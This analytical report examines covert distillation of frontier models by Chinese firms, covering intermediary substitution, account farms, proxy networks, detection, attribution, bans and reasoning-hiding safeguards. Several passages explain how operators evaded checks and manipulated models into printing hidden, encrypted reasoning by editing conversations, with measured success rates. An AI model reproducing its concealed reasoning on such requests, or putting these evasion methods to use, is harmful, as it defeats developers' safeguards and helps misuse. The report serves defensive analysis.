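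*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, through 20 intermediaries. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it answered correctly and cheaper models tended to get wrong. They put each question to the intermediary and the official API five times. Seven of the ten intermediaries that charged less than the official price gave answers that differed significantly from the official API's for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. At one that charged less, the model sold as Opus 5 answered about 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 99% for Opus 5 through Anthropic. With only 20 intermediaries, the difference between the price groups could still be chance (p = 0.07).

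When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of intermediary and model had changed from apparently honest to suspicious or the reverse. A customer who tests a service once therefore learns little about what it will deliver next month. The test can also miss a seller that cheats only some of the time. When the team simulated a service that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, the test detected the substitution in only 4% of runs.

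Five intermediaries reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. This can reduce or wipe out the discount. If a seller charges a tenth of the official price but adds 4,200 tokens to a request of 1,000, the customer pays 52% of the official price for the input. The team could compare bills with account balances at six services, and at one of them customers paid for the extra tokens. The count alone does not prove fraud, because the intermediary may have sent extra instructions to the model.

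Neither audit measures the Chinese market as a whole. Wu and colleagues did not choose their services at random, and they left out any that lacked an English interface or did not accept cards or PayPal, which would exclude many stations that serve customers in China. Zhang and colleagues did not test Claude. But both teams found the problem at services that customers could easily choose, and neither found a simple way to rule it out.

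A developer that buys answers through an intermediary to train its own model may therefore be training on answers from a different model than the one it meant to copy. If a quarter of 100,000 answers came from a weaker model, the developer would train on 25,000 of that model's answers, including its mistakes, without knowing which they were. It could discard wrong answers to mathematics problems and programs that fail a test, but filtering legal analyses or essays would be much harder because there is no simple test to separate good answers from plausible ones.

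### Closing the routes

The easiest routes to close are the ones that large companies used under their own names, because a developer or cloud company could look up the parent companies of its bigger customers without inconveniencing anyone else. Closing the routes that depend on personal accounts would affect many more people, because a ByteDance engineer with a foreign card and a VPN is hard to distinguish from a tourist or a journalist protecting her sources.

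| Route | Checks it defeats | Who could notice | Cost to honest users of closing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate accounts used through an overseas office | Location, and ownership if the seller does not look up the parent | The developer, from the subsidiary's name | Ownership papers for business customers, and lost access for some staff who connect through a regional office |
| Personal subscriptions that an employer refunds | Location, ownership and payment | The employer, and the developer if something reveals the user's real location | Blocked VPNs for travellers and people who value privacy, and identity checks for private users |
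| Cloud purchases by an overseas subsidiary | Location and ownership | The cloud company, from its contract and bills | Longer forms and slower approval for cloud customers |
| Shell companies that sign their own contracts | All four: location, ownership, payment and identity | The formation agent and the bank, and the developer if it traces the money | Weeks of paperwork for real start-ups |
| Accounts opened by paid strangers | Payment and identity | The broker, and the developer if the user changes after the check | Repeated face checks, and refusals for people with poor cameras or unusual papers |
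| Transfer stations | All four, depending on the accounts they buy | The operator, and the developer if it compares many accounts | Less free credit, fewer student discounts and stricter limits on heavy use |

Stricter identity checks would burden some honest users without any gain in security, because an excluded company can get access another way. If Anthropic required a passport from every private user, ByteDance's engineers could use a transfer station, which might already have paid someone in Indonesia to pass the check. The engineers would get less reliable answers and less privacy, so the stricter check would still make Claude less useful to them.

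### Enough for an office, too little for training

An access route that meets an office's needs may supply far too few answers for a large training project. The Insider reports that Anthropic has accused operators linked to Alibaba of making almost 29 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 640,000 a day. A group of 1,000 engineers doing ordinary work, each making 100 exchanges a day, would need about 290 days to reach that total.

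Their exchanges would also be less useful for training a general model, which requires questions across many subjects and levels of difficulty, because engineers ask about their own company's software. An employer could ask staff to run prepared questions through their personal subscriptions, but these limit how much each person can use in a given period. The employer would also have to collect the answers from thousands of private accounts.

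A cloud contract can supply much more, because the customer pays for each token and can send requests automatically. But the subsidiary would pay full price, and the cloud company would record the volume under the subsidiary's name. A group that already spends hundreds of millions of dollars on Azure might hide a training project in its normal usage, though a smaller company probably could not.

Transfer stations offer high-volume access at a low price, but some answers may come from another model. Their operators could also combine stored records of many customers' office work into one large training set. A station with 10,000 customers who each made 50 exchanges a day would collect 500,000 a day, close to the rate in the Alibaba accusation. The operator could sell these records without sending Claude any extra requests, so Anthropic would see no unusual questions.

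Small projects don't need any of this. Fifty engineers who each had 100 exchanges with Claude could collect 5,000 answers in a day, about as many as the Shanghai Jiao Tong project collected from o1.

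## Detecting covert use and tracing it to a firm

A developer is unlikely to notice fifty engineers who each collect a hundred answers in a day. A campaign of millions of exchanges leaves more traces, but its operators usually spread it over thousands of accounts so that each looks like an ordinary customer's. The developer has to notice that one operator is running many accounts and then find out which firm is using them, and it may manage only one of these tasks.

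### Signs that accounts belong together

If 300 accounts in different names share a payment card, one person or company is probably paying for all of them. A university department might do that for its students, so a shared card alone is weak evidence of covert use. An operator can also avoid this link by paying for each account separately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, which it ties to Alibaba, that used virtual payment cards, disposable email addresses and residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary home internet connections.

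Network addresses raise the same difficulty, because a large office may send everyone's traffic through one address. They are more useful when the developer already has a reason to suspect an address. Anthropic once found that the operator of a new account had logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus.

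Timing can help distinguish software from people, who sleep and take weekends off. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs that three American security agencies recommend watching for. They include constant use around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage, and sudden changes in the details that identify a user. But a hospital that uses a model to sort messages overnight could also show constant use. Coordination between accounts is stronger evidence. The accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic, which suggested that software was dividing the work among them.

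A developer can check a user's claimed location against their time zone. A coding tool that runs on the user's computer can read its time-zone setting, which a VPN doesn't change, and the developer can see when an account is busiest. Working hours might reveal that an account registered in California belongs to someone in Shenzhen, but they don't help if the account is registered in Singapore, which keeps the same time as China. Customers may also object to software that inspects their computers, as Alibaba did when it banned Claude Code.

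The wording of requests is harder to disguise, because the operator needs answers of a particular kind. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request looks harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Repetition alone is not enough to identify covert use, since a software firm that builds a product on Claude may send the same instructions with every user's request.

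The developer also has to consider what the answers could be used for. Some of the DeepSeek accounts asked Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide. These grades are useful in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task many times and learns from its scores. Other requests were for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer. Models often work through a problem in text that the developer hides from the customer or shows only in summary. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, this text can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes it especially valuable for training another model.

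All these methods depend on records, but some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps none of their exchanges. Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements as one way researchers linked to hostile states evade its controls. A developer could offer fewer such agreements, but law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want them.

### From a group of accounts to a company

If 5,000 accounts clearly share an operator and that operator runs a transfer station, its customers may include students, a bank and several AI laboratories. Anthropic found that requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that also develops AI models, came through accounts it had linked to Alibaba. Counting all their traffic as Alibaba's would overstate Alibaba's use, so a developer has to sort individual requests by customer. Anthropic has not explained how it did this.

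Request metadata, the technical details that software sends with a request, can help identify who is behind an account. In the February case, Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched other metadata to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Such a match is good evidence of who sent a request, unless someone copied the details to mislead the developer. It is weaker evidence that the company ordered the work, but an employee acting alone is unlikely to run hundreds of accounts and make millions of exchanges.

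Laboratories can also reveal themselves by using Claude for their own engineering. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. SenseTime then used Claude to write the software for its distillation project and to launch and monitor training. The purchases would not have appeared in Anthropic's traffic, so Anthropic presumably learned of them from the engineering work.

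A firm may send requests that its customers wrote. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, Moonshot's own model. Over ten days it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek did something similar with requests from selected customers who used its models through outside coding tools, including Claude Code. If Anthropic had looked only at the content of the requests, it might have attributed them to the customers.

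Anthropic believes one of those customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. The customer asked Kimi to judge whether someone was behaving abnormally, using material from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, and Moonshot sent the request to Claude. The customer apparently did not know that Claude was involved and had done nothing to get round Anthropic's rules. A developer that wants to keep its model from an army therefore has to watch for commercial firms that pass on requests as well as for the army's own accounts.

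### The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

According to Computer Weekly, Google complained on 12 February 2026 of growing attempts to distil its Gemini models and described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. Anthropic's accusation eleven days later covered more than 16 million exchanges, of which it attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

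DeepSeek's share was less than 1%, but even a few exchanges can be valuable if they supply grades or reasoning. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders, in a form that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these examples to teach its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. An ordinary American or European customer would be unlikely to need them, so these requests also support the attribution to DeepSeek.

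Moonshot used several types of account and several ways of reaching Claude, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. MiniMax's campaign concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Anthropic discovered it while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch is suspicious mainly because supposedly unrelated accounts made it together, since ordinary customers also try new models quickly.

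Anthropic didn't say which of the three developers used the proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said the campaigns lasted from weeks to months, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. None of the developers had replied to Fox News when it published the story.

### Alibaba in June and seven firms in September

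On 10 June 2026, ahead of a hearing on AI, Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and the senior opposition member of the US Senate Banking Committee. In the letter, it attributed that spring's almost 29 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. The operators used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts up to 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

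In September Anthropic published larger figures and named more firms. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. It counted over 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, over 3.4 million from Zhipu in 17 days of June and July, and over 400,000 from Xiaomi in 20 days of March and April. These five counts total about 190 million. Anthropic also accused SenseTime and MiniMax but gave no totals for them. Alibaba again did not immediately respond, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

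The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate of about 860,000 exchanges was more than half of Alibaba's average of 1.6 million.

Alibaba's two totals also overlap, so adding them would double-count the exchanges from May and early June. If the spring rate of 640,000 exchanges a day was steady and the June count was complete, about 23 million of the 151 million came between 1 May and 5 June, leaving 128 million for the next 56 days, or about 2.3 million a day. The campaign therefore continued after 5 June, and either Alibaba's operators used Claude more than three times as heavily after the letter as before it, or Anthropic had missed much of their traffic in June.

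The number of exchanges also doesn't show how many training examples a firm obtained. Zhipu used most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it over ten days in June to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges it relayed for its customers, but Anthropic did not say what share. Xiaomi replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude and kept the results for training instead of sending Claude's answers to those users.

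### OpenAI's case against people linked to Moonshot

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign that targeted its models' hidden reasoning instead of their ordinary answers. According to the company, the operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning in readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

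One of their methods used the encrypted copy of a model's reasoning that OpenAI gives to the customer's software. The software sends this copy back with later requests so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The operators copied the encrypted text from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write out what it contained. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek did much the same with Claude.

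OpenAI first saw this activity on 1 July, at a low volume. On 24 and 25 July it recorded 16,000 requests that followed one extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. It then searched for related wording and found a larger group of more than 15,000 users, whose activity it had stopped by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI could search for the unusual request even though no single account had done much.

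OpenAI was less sure who was responsible. It could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one group, and it attributed only a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not say how many users that cluster included, which models the operators targeted or how often they succeeded. The 15,000 users therefore cover the whole campaign, and Moonshot's share could be small.

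Some of the early requests may have come from independent researchers, who tested this kind of attack on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and reported the weakness to the companies. Their paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, supports the claim that the method worked, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot used it.

OpenAI said on 20 November that it acts every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in attempts to copy its models. It attributed some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot (OKdiario, *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*).

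### Why each account looks ordinary

Dividing the disclosed exchanges by the number of accounts shows that many of the accounts did little. The table's inputs are rounded, and several are minimums.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | 16 million | 24,000 | Weeks to months | Unknown (667 in total) |
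| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 857 |
| Moonshot's relayed customer requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Zhipu's processing of Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Extraction requests to OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

A programmer with a coding assistant can easily make 26 requests in a morning. A daily limit low enough to stop the average account in Alibaba's spring campaign would therefore stop many honest customers too. The operators could also open more accounts. If Anthropic had halved the number of requests each account could make, they would have needed about 50,000 accounts instead of 25,000.

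However, the number of exchanges per account varied widely. In February, Moonshot made its 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of more than 3,400 each, which is about five times the average for the three developers together. Some accounts may also have carried requests from unrelated customers that the totals may leave out, so their full traffic could have been heavier than the averages.

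Limits on single accounts can still catch careless or hurried operators. Alibaba's peak required more than 850 exchanges a day from each account, and Zhipu's 273 accounts averaged about 280 if they sent all the requests in that row. A developer would have a fair chance of noticing accounts that busy, but it is much less likely to notice one that relays six requests a day for Moonshot unless it compares that account with thousands of others.

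### An illustration of false alarms

A detector with a low error rate can still flag more honest customers than dishonest ones. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, 5,000 of them covert, and its detector flags 90% of the covert accounts and 0.1% of the others. It would flag 4,500 covert accounts and about 10,000 honest ones. These figures are invented, since developers seldom publish real error rates.

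The detector finds 4,500 covert accounts (5,000 × 0.9). It also flags 9,995 honest ones (9,995,000 × 0.001), so only 31% of the flagged accounts are covert. If the developer closed every flagged account, more than two honest customers would lose access for each covert account closed.

A second check can help greatly. Suppose the developer examines the payment details of all the flagged accounts, and this catches 90% of the covert ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. About 4,050 covert accounts and 100 honest ones remain flagged, so nearly 98% of them are covert. But this works only if the two checks are wrong about different customers. A company whose staff share a payment card may also share a network address and a set of standard instructions, so it could fail every check for the same innocent reason.

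The developer would do better to look for connections among the flagged accounts. Honest customers flagged by chance should have little in common, while covert accounts may share proxies or start and stop together. A reviewer could then examine a few dozen groups instead of 14,500 separate accounts. Knowing which firm is responsible also becomes useful here, because Anthropic tries to act against whole organisations instead of individual accounts.

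The first detector in the example also misses 500 accounts. At 26 exchanges a day each, those accounts could together collect 13,000 answers daily, enough for a small training project.

Even a correct identification doesn't show that the use was dangerous. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some could have had harmful uses. All may have broken Anthropic's rules, but a developer with few investigators would want to examine the dangerous ones first.

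### How far to trust the attributions

Anthropic attributed both the February and the September campaigns to particular laboratories with "high confidence". Analysts generally use this phrase when they think their evidence is good and consistent, though they could still be wrong. Anthropic gave no probability and did not report how often its earlier attributions had been right. The phrase is best read as the judgement of people who have seen the logs and work for the company making the accusation.

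That judgement is more reliable for some claims than for others. Anthropic is well placed to know that thousands of accounts acted together, because this happened on its own servers. Linking the accounts to a firm takes more inference, though metadata that leads to named employees is strong evidence. The claim that Claude's answers helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 concerns events on Alibaba's computers. Anthropic may have learned about them from requests in which Alibaba's engineers asked Claude for help with their training systems, but it did not publish those requests. Klein acknowledged in February that the company could not measure precisely how much the laboratories had gained.

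Anthropic has even weaker evidence for its suspicions about motives. It says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose its parent. The service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that MiniMax wanted to collect users' exchanges with them. But many transfer stations have a commercial reason to focus on American models, because customers in China can buy Chinese ones directly. The hidden ownership would be better evidence, but Anthropic did not name the shell company, so nobody else can look it up. Anthropic also says Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of one of its models partly to collect conversations for distillation, but companies often offer free trials to attract customers.

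Outsiders can check very little of the rest. Anthropic published totals, dates and descriptions of methods, but not the logs or the metadata that connected accounts to people. It has a good reason to withhold these, since operators could use them to avoid detection. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the traffic with the company's public product plans, but readers can see only the plans.

The accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek are better supported because OpenAI has made similar ones. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain its models' outputs for distillation and had found ways round its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The two accusers compete with each other, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. But they also compete with the firms they accuse and share technical information about these campaigns,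 so their findings are not fully independent. Google also accused Chinese companies in February (Uren 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*).

The American government has also supported the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun. Five of them also appear in Anthropic's September report. The agencies have sources that no company has, but Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so some of the government's evidence may have come from Anthropic.

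Parts of the government's advisory also look unreliable. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have combined several campaigns. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used. OpenAI published that model's weights, so Moonshot could have run it without an account.

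The advisory and Anthropic's report are also hard to reconcile about Moonshot. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic says that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was Zhipu's. These problems are a reason not to treat the advisory's lists as precise, though they do not show that the six companies are innocent.

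In July 2026 Moonshot directly denied one accusation, that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm the accusation at the time. OpenAI's later findings do not settle the dispute, because the surge in requests came in late July, when K3 was already in use or about to be. Moonshot's denial came before OpenAI and Anthropic published their findings in September, and it did not address whether Moonshot's staff had used false accounts.

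eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the American government's claims as lacking factual and legal grounds. A firm would struggle to dispute the attribution in detail without knowing which accounts Anthropic had linked to it. An independent reviewer could test the attribution by examining the logs in confidence and hearing the firm's reply, without teaching other operators how to avoid detection.

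## Responding to covert use: bans, shared warnings and less useful outputs

A developer that finds a group of covert accounts can close them at once or leave them open for a while to learn more. It can also limit their use, warn other companies, sue the firm behind them, or change the model's outputs to make them less useful for training. A quick ban stops those accounts from collecting answers, but the operators can open new ones, so developers increasingly combine bans with other measures. Several of these measures also make the model less convenient for honest customers.

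### Closing the accounts or watching them first

A developer can learn about a covert campaign from accounts that are still open. Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which it would have missed if it had already closed every account. The shift suggested that MiniMax wanted the newest model's abilities in particular and could change its collection quickly. A developer that knows this can watch most closely in the first hours after a release.

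While a developer watches covert accounts, their operator keeps collecting answers. Anthropic didn't say how long it watched MiniMax or whether it left the accounts open on purpose. If the 13 million exchanges were spread evenly over 60 days, each extra week of watching would have given MiniMax about 1.5 million more. That may be acceptable if watching helps the developer find the rest of the network, but not if a user wants help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, because a single answer could do harm.

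Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so Anthropic requires safeguards that analyze usage data stored over a period of time for its most capable models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Customers who use these models for confidential work have to accept that Anthropic keeps more of their data.

### The bans so far

By October 2026 Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation campaigns, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French report on Anthropic's announcement, says some bans came less than two hours after an operation began. OpenAI closes accounts every week, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the pace rose significantly over the summer.

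OpenAI has also banned users with apparent ties to foreign authorities. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's February 2026 threat report covered accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, as well as influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Such users may need only a few exchanges, so banning them immediately matters more than it does for a firm that needs millions of answers.

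The number of bans doesn't show how much use they prevented, because a reseller's network replaces each account it loses, as Anthropic acknowledged in February.

### What it costs to replace an account

Suppose Anthropic closed all 24,000 accounts it reported in February and each cost an illustrative $20 to replace. The operators would pay $480,000, which a large company could easily afford. That is 3 cents for each of their 16 million exchanges.

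The cost per exchange is the price of an account divided by the number of exchanges it makes before the developer closes it. Accounts in the February campaigns averaged 667 exchanges. An account making 26 exchanges a day, the average in Alibaba's spring campaign, would need to last about 26 days to reach 667. The table shows how the cost per exchange rises if accounts are closed sooner or cost more. The lowest account price, $3, is roughly what brokers in Indonesia paid for each account opened.

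| How long an account lasts | Exchanges before the ban | Cost per exchange at $3 | At $20 | At $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 days | 676 | 0.4 cents | 3 cents | 15 cents |
| One week | 182 | 1.6 cents | 11 cents | 55 cents |
| One day | 26 | 12 cents | 77 cents | $3.85 |
| Two hours | About 2 | $1.38 | $9.23 | $46.15 |

If an answer cost 10 cents through the API, replacing $20 accounts would cost more than the answers when each account lasted less than about eight days. If accounts lasted one day, replacing them over 16 million exchanges would cost about $12 million, enough for even a large company to notice. If they lasted two hours, the operators would need more than 7 million accounts, costing about $148 million, and would probably run out of people willing to pass identity checks before they got that many.

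Operators can respond by using each account faster. At the peak rate in Alibaba's campaign, 857 exchanges a day, an account would make about 71 exchanges in two hours, and the cost per exchange for a $20 account would fall to about 28 cents. But busy accounts are easier to detect. Bans therefore work best when they are fast and the developer watches for sudden heavy use.

They do much less against small projects. Even at $9.23 per exchange, 5,000 answers would cost about $46,000, which a company could pay if the answers were valuable enough.

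### Limits and charges

A developer that isn't sure about an account can lower its usage limit instead of closing it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic progressively reduces the quotas of suspected accounts. An honest customer keeps some service while the developer investigates, and a covert user may take longer to realise that the developer has noticed. However, the covert user still gets some answers and can add accounts to make up for the lower limit.

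Since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block. According to KultureGeek, the charge applies where Anthropic puts the filter's error rate below 0.1%. Operators often try many versions of a request to find one that works, and the charge makes this more expensive.

That rate is low, but if it applies to each request, a company that sends 10,000 harmless requests a day could have up to ten blocked by mistake, and might have to pay for them. The blocked requests may also be concentrated among a few customers whose ordinary work resembles distillation. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic also gave up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks.

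### Warning other companies

An operator banned from Claude may move to OpenAI's models the same day. If Anthropic passes on what it knows, OpenAI can look for the same proxies, payment cards or wording before the operator collects many answers. In February, Anthropic said it was sharing these details, which security specialists call indicators, with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. Sharing can also improve attribution, and Anthropic said other companies had in some cases seen the same operators on their own platforms.

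OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, relied on people familiar with the arrangement. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment. Cybersecurity companies have long exchanged information about attackers in much the same way.

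Indicators go out of date when operators change their cards and addresses, so a warning that takes a week to arrive may be of little use. Shared warnings can also spread mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly flags a university's network address and two other developers block it without checking, the university loses three suppliers instead of one. Each recipient should respond to a warning by checking its own records, and the sender should withdraw warnings that prove wrong.

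Competition law is another obstacle, because these companies are rivals. American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors that limit trade, and a joint decision not to serve certain customers may violate it even when each company could lawfully refuse them on its own. According to Hindustan Times, the companies have limited what they share because they are unsure what existing guidance allows.

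The safest information to share is probably technical, such as the address of a proxy that sent fraudulent traffic, with each company deciding for itself how to respond. An agreement to refuse all Chinese-owned customers would be riskier because it would cover many companies that had done nothing wrong. Companies should not share prices or sales plans.

Some lawyers think the companies are too cautious. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already gives them several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection. But the companies have reason to be nervous. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The suit doesn't concern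 shared indicators, and it may fail, but it shows that customers will sue over cooperation that the companies describe as a safety measure.

### Suing the firm behind the accounts

Unlike a ban, a lawsuit could make the firm pay for answers it has already taken or stop using them. The simplest claim would be breach of contract. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the three Chinese laboratories of breaking "corporate law", but the statement it quoted mentioned only Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. Use of false identities might also support a claim under computer fraud law.

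To win damages, Anthropic would have to prove who ran the accounts and how much it had lost, both of which are difficult. The operators paid for at least some of their usage, and it is hard to estimate how many customers a rival gained because Claude's answers improved its model. If the firm's assets were all in China, Anthropic might also struggle to collect, since Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments. A reseller's shell company in the United States would be easier to pursue but might have no money. A large group's Singapore subsidiary could be a better target if evidence connected it to the accounts.

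The firm could also ask to see the logs that Anthropic has kept private, though a judge can restrict who sees them. The firm could then answer the evidence in detail. The responses Anthropic listed in February did not include a lawsuit.

### Hiding the model's reasoning

Bans and lawsuits come after an operator has collected some of the model's outputs. A developer can also make each output less useful, most simply by hiding the model's reasoning or showing only a summary of it.

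OpenAI tested how much hiding a model's reasoning matters with an experiment on cybersecurity skills. It trained copies of the same student model either on what customers normally see (final answers, summaries of the reasoning and records of the tools the teacher model used) or on the teacher's exact reasoning. The students trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, and they kept an advantage after further training when they could use more computation per task. This supports hiding the reasoning, though OpenAI ran the study itself and has a commercial reason to hide it. Even when the reasoning is hidden, a student can still learn from the answers and summaries.

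Hiding a model's full reasoning hurts customers who use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to find out why an agent went wrong. He concedes that the reasoning isn't always reliable but says it is often the first sign of trouble, and sometimes lets customers stop an agent before it destroys something. A summary may leave out the step that mattered. A developer could show the full reasoning to customers it trusts, but it would then depend on its customer checks again.

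Hiding the reasoning is also not enough if an operator can persuade the model to repeat it. OpenAI therefore trains its models to refuse such requests and runs filters on requests and replies. The filters also check the instructions a model sends to outside tools, since it might otherwise copy its reasoning into them.

In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The results combine attacks by six models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. OpenAI recorded 16,000 extraction requests on two days in July. At the earlier-request rates, these would have yielded about 8,600 pieces of reasoning under the old safeguards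 and 32 under the new ones. Real operators may do better or worse than OpenAI's automated attackers, especially once they have had time to study the new safeguards.

### Limits on edited conversations and older models

Anthropic's main change of autumn 2026 protects the encrypted reasoning, stored in "thinking blocks", that a customer's software sends back with each request. An operator could edit the messages before a block, for example by inserting new instructions, and get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it.

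According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, when a customer sends back a block of Claude's reasoning, the API now checks that the instructions, tools and earlier messages are the same ones that produced it. If anything has changed, the API rejects the request. The customer can instead choose to have the affected blocks removed, and Claude then answers without that reasoning.

The rule first applied only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, the group in which Anthropic saw the most abuse. It covered those accounts on Claude Fable 5.1, and later on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Operators with older accounts could still edit conversations on these models, which presumably made older accounts more valuable to resellers. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every API account.

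Anthropic also no longer lets earlier models read reasoning from Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. Otherwise, an operator could collect an encrypted block of reasoning from a new model and ask an older one, with weaker safeguards, to print it. On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. This makes bans more effective, because an operator can't simply move its saved blocks to a new account and extract the reasoning there.

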